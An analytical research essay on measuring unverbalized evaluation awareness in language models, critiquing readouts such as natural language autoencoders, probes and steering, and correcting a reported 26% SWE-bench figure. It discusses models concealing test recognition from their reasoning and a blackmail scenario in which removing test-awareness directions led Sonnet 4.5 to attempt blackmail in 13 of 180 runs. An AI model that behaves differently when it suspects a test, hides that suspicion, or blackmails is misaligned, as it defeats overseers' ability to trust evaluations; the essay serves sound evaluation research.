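Developers test new models in simulated situations, and the results mean less if a model recognises the simulation and behaves differently because of it. The usual way to detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that show how little such a search may reveal. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the UK AI Security Institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Fewer remarks may therefore mean only that the model leaves more of what it recognises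 out of its written reasoning, which is why researchers have turned to readouts.

### The readings and the claim

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the best-known figures. The verbalizer's descriptions showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in open-source software. The figure was under 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test there.

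To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and produced a description at each one. They counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found recognition of the test in any of the 50 descriptions.

The Jacobian lens gave a similar reading for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a simulated office, the model learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

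This section checks whether Opus 4.6, while working on a SWE-bench problem, represents that it is being tested. The model might represent only that the text resembles a benchmark, or only that the situation is artificial, and these weaker claims are easy to confuse with the first. For example, a programmer can recognise a famous exercise without thinking that anyone is marking the answer.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that would expose it |
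|---|---|
| The reading reflects benchmark formatting | Put real requests into the benchmark's format, and test questions into ordinary messages |
| The prompt contains words such as "test" | Remove those words, and add them to requests that are not tests |
| The verbalizer guesses from the text | Keep the text and change the model or its activations |
| The scorer reads loosely | Have people grade borderline descriptions without knowing their source |

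### Benchmark formatting

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran the comparison in the table's first row. A standard probe was trained on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from people's opening messages to a chatbot, of matched length. Devbunova then had another model rewrite real chatbot messages as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations, but none of the opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, although those came from a test. Rewriting the chatbot messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the questions' layout rather than their formality.

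A probe trained on all four kinds of text did much better, misclassifying only 7.2% of the reformatted messages and recognising every line from the dialogue benchmark. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the context once format no longer predicted the label. That conclusion seems too generous, because a single line of dialogue gives no sign that anyone is testing the reader. A probe that recognises all such lines has more likely learned what that dataset looks like. Neither probe classified any prompt from two safety benchmarks as an evaluation.

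Models show the same weakness when asked directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models whether transcripts came from tests. The best model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Devbunova's four kinds of text, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. But a probe trained on a different set of questions still scored at least 0.98 after rewrites that cut Gemma's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. The probe therefore still works when the wording changes, but these rewrites did not separate format from purpose the way Devbunova's design does.

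The model may also use format as evidence that it is being tested, in which case format is not a rival explanation. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and to leave that suspicion out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%, although the format of the questions had not changed. So the symbol tracked the model's conclusion about whether it was being tested more closely than the format that usually led to that conclusion.

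In one of the benchmarks, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973, so a readout could do very well there just by detecting which word was present.

The closest published comparison for the SWE-bench reading is a set of "realism edits", in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. The edits changed both the format and the apparent purpose of the prompts, so either could explain the fall. A real user's bug report in SWE-bench's format would help separate the two, but that comparison is missing.

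### Words about testing

A coding task may mention software tests, which are unrelated to evaluating a model. A readout could pick up the word "test" or the topic of testing even if the model doesn't represent that it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their measurement on 50 internal coding sessions, it flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

The realism edits don't settle this, because they left the system prompts unchanged, along with any such words in them. A researcher also can't correct for a mention of testing by subtracting a fixed amount. When Nayan and colleagues added a statement about being tested to the system prompt, 21 of 35 models became worse at telling evaluations from real use and 14 became better.

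### A verbalizer that recognises the benchmark

Text inversion is a particular risk with a famous benchmark, because the verbalizer might recognise the benchmark even if the model under study had not. The verbalizer's early training makes this more likely, because it learned to imitate summaries written to instructions that listed genre as a feature to consider. One description that counted as test recognition identified the text's genre as an LLM evaluation.

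Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training for reconstruction cannot prevent this, because it rewards descriptions that identify the activation even if they explain it wrongly. For example, the description "SWE-bench task" would help reconstruct an activation over SWE-bench code even if the model had never formed that thought.

Some evidence suggests that verbalizers can do more than recognise text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving identical text to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The same verbalizer gave three different answers, which it could not have done from the text alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B inferred facts such as an essay writer's native language more accurately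 from the verbalizer's descriptions than from the essay itself, for almost all of 32 question wordings.

The secret-word experiment is more relevant here, because in the other one the verbalizer might have done some of the inferring. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the verbalizer's own processing. A design similar to the secret-word experiment would work for test recognition. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one that takes a certain kind of coding task for a test and one that doesn't, and give both the same task. If the verbalizer described a test in both cases, it would be describing the text of the task rather than whether the model took it for a test.

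### A scorer that reads loosely

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. This shows that the grader applies their rule, but the rule is broad. A description counted as aware if it called the text "consistent with swebench task format" or mentioned a question in the style of GPQA, a science benchmark. A description that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not count. Some of the 26% may therefore be descriptions that name a dataset without attributing any belief to the model. It would help to report these separately from descriptions such as "this is a safety evaluation context".

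Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions qualifies also magnifies small errors. If each description had a 0.6% chance of being a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the method would flag 26% of transcripts by mistake. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, which implies an error rate below 0.02% per description for that kind of text. For false alarms to explain the whole result, the error rate would have to be about 30 times higher on SWE-bench. That large a difference is possible if the verbalizer tends to name benchmarks in response to their format.

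Error rates can differ this much between concepts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often a verbalizer named the wrong secret word. Most words rarely appeared by mistake, but for one Qwen model "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it did not belong. The error rates for "benchmark" and "evaluation" therefore need to be measured individually.

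### How Anthropic corroborated the readings

Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether measured awareness changed as expected. First, they used the realism edits. Second, they compared sixteen evaluations with real use. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Third, they steered the model along the difference between its activations for a prompt describing it as undergoing testing and for a matched control prompt. This raised and lowered measured awareness as expected on all six evaluations they tried.

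*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats these checks with a simple lens score, which measures how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear compared with 100 unrelated words. Steering moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations. The realism edits lowered it on all eleven, significantly on eight. The comparison with real use was less clear, since only ten of the sixteen evaluations scored higher than claude.ai conversations.

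The two tools also tended to agree on individual positions. In simulated audits of Opus 4.6, the verbalizer method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, and the lens score separated these from a sample of the others with a score of 0.853. Since every transcript was a test, this agreement cannot come from a general difference between tests and real use. But both tools might still be reacting to passages about something fake.

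Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only benchmark formatting or an artificial prompt would have moved the same way under all three changes. They are right about the realism edits and the comparison with real use. Steering is a little different because its direction came from a statement about testing. It is a good positive control, since it shows that the verbalizer responds when researchers add that direction, but it can't show that the same direction produced the readings on unsteered SWE-bench transcripts.

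### What interventions showed

The strongest causal evidence comes from the blackmail scenario. The lens team deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "testing", from Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with a blackmail attempt rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

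The difference between 13 and 0 is unlikely to be chance, although the runs came from only six prompts. However, the experiment compared deleting the words with deleting nothing. Deleting 28 equally active but unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from damage to the model's reasoning.

Most of the 28 words are about artificiality, and only a few are about testing. In another of the team's experiments, a sparse autoencoder direction that responded to hoax and April Fools' science papers was also active on the blackmail prompt. When the team suppressed this direction, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. The model may therefore conclude that it is in a test partly because the emails look fake.

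Experiments on open models confirm that such directions can affect behaviour, but not always in the same way. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Steering towards "evaluation" made Llama less safe, the opposite of what the blackmail result suggests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering raised the rate at which the model QwQ showed awareness of a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, or lowered it to 0.8%.

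Random directions may be too weak a control for these experiments. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering an open model with sycophancy-related features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. A change in the model's output about tests is therefore poor evidence that the direction means what its label suggests.

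*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that steering along a probe's direction made models mention tests more. Without steering, the probe's score was barely related to whether a model mentioned a test, and for most of the six models a random direction predicted this about as well. But few responses mentioned a test, which left little for the probe to predict.

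### Correcting the 26%

Suppose that the model represents a test in a share t of transcripts. The method flags a share d of those (the detection rate) and a share f of the rest (the false-positive rate). The observed rate is then t × d + (1 − t) × f, and solving for t gives

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With 26% observed and an assumed detection rate of 70%, the answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

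| False-positive rate | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 / 0.69 | 36% |
| 15% | 0.11 / 0.55 | 20% |
| 26% | 0 / 0.44 | 0% |

The false-positive rate has to be measured on prompts that look like SWE-bench but are not tests. The figure of under 1% from user traffic doesn't measure this, because most of those conversations look nothing like a benchmark, and a readout that responds to benchmark format rather than to being tested would rarely produce a false positive on them.

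Internal coding sessions are closer to SWE-bench. The method flagged 2 of 50, and a false-positive rate of 4% would give a true rate of 33%. With so few sessions, the false-positive rate could be as high as 14%, which would reduce the true rate to 21%. These sessions also lack the benchmark's format. A better control would be new bug reports from people who need the fix, presented in SWE-bench's format with the same tools. If the method flagged 15 of 100 such reports, the false-positive rate would probably lie between 9% and 23%, and the true rate between about 6% and 28%.

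The model might mistake some of the real reports in this control for tests. Flagging those would be correct, because the claim is about what the model represents. The share of real reports flagged is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which makes the corrected figure a lower limit on the true rate.

The detection rate is just as uncertain. In the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than Claude stated it openly, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement showed no sign of it. If the detection rate were 40% and the false-positive rate 1%, the true rate would be 64%. Detection can be measured in Donnelly and colleagues' model because the § symbol marks the prompts it classifies as tests. The best versions of the probes, Jacobian lens and activation oracles they tried had median scores across four benchmarks of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively.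 They did not test natural language autoencoders, and their model relies mostly on the cues of exam-style questions, so these scores don't give a detection rate for SWE-bench.

For some purposes, the true rate of suspicion matters less than how far it exceeds the rate in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment. If real users bring the same tasks, suspicion caused by the task will arise in deployment too, and the evaluation still predicts how the model will behave there.

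### The verdict under each claim

| Claim | Verdict on the SWE-bench reading |
|---|---|
| Encoded | Well supported for "this resembles a benchmark", but not yet for "I am being tested" |
| Inferred | Plausible but open, since the verbalizer may have recognised the benchmark itself |
| Unprompted | Fairly well supported for whatever the reading detects, since nobody asked about testing, but words in the prompt remain a possible cause |
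| Used | No direct evidence on SWE-bench |

There is stronger evidence that the model uses what the blackmail reading describes, because deleting the words changed what Sonnet 4.5 did. But that result comes from a different model, a different tool and a far more theatrical prompt, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 uses what was read on coding problems. The 26% is most useful for comparing evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend. They state that their measurement is not calibrated and that the rule of any one in 50 tokens is arbitrary.

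### What a paper should disclose

A paper that reports a reading of this kind should give:

- the exact claim, with examples of borderline descriptions that did and did not count
- the full prompt, including the system prompt and any words related to the concept
- which layers and tokens the researchers read, when they chose them, and how they combined the results
- the false-positive rate on matched prompts without the property, with the number of prompts
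- the detection rate on cases where the state is known to be present, or a statement that nobody has measured it
- the score of a predictor that sees only the text
- the effect of each intervention beside a matched control, and the model and task it applies to
- the observed and corrected rates, both with their uncertainty
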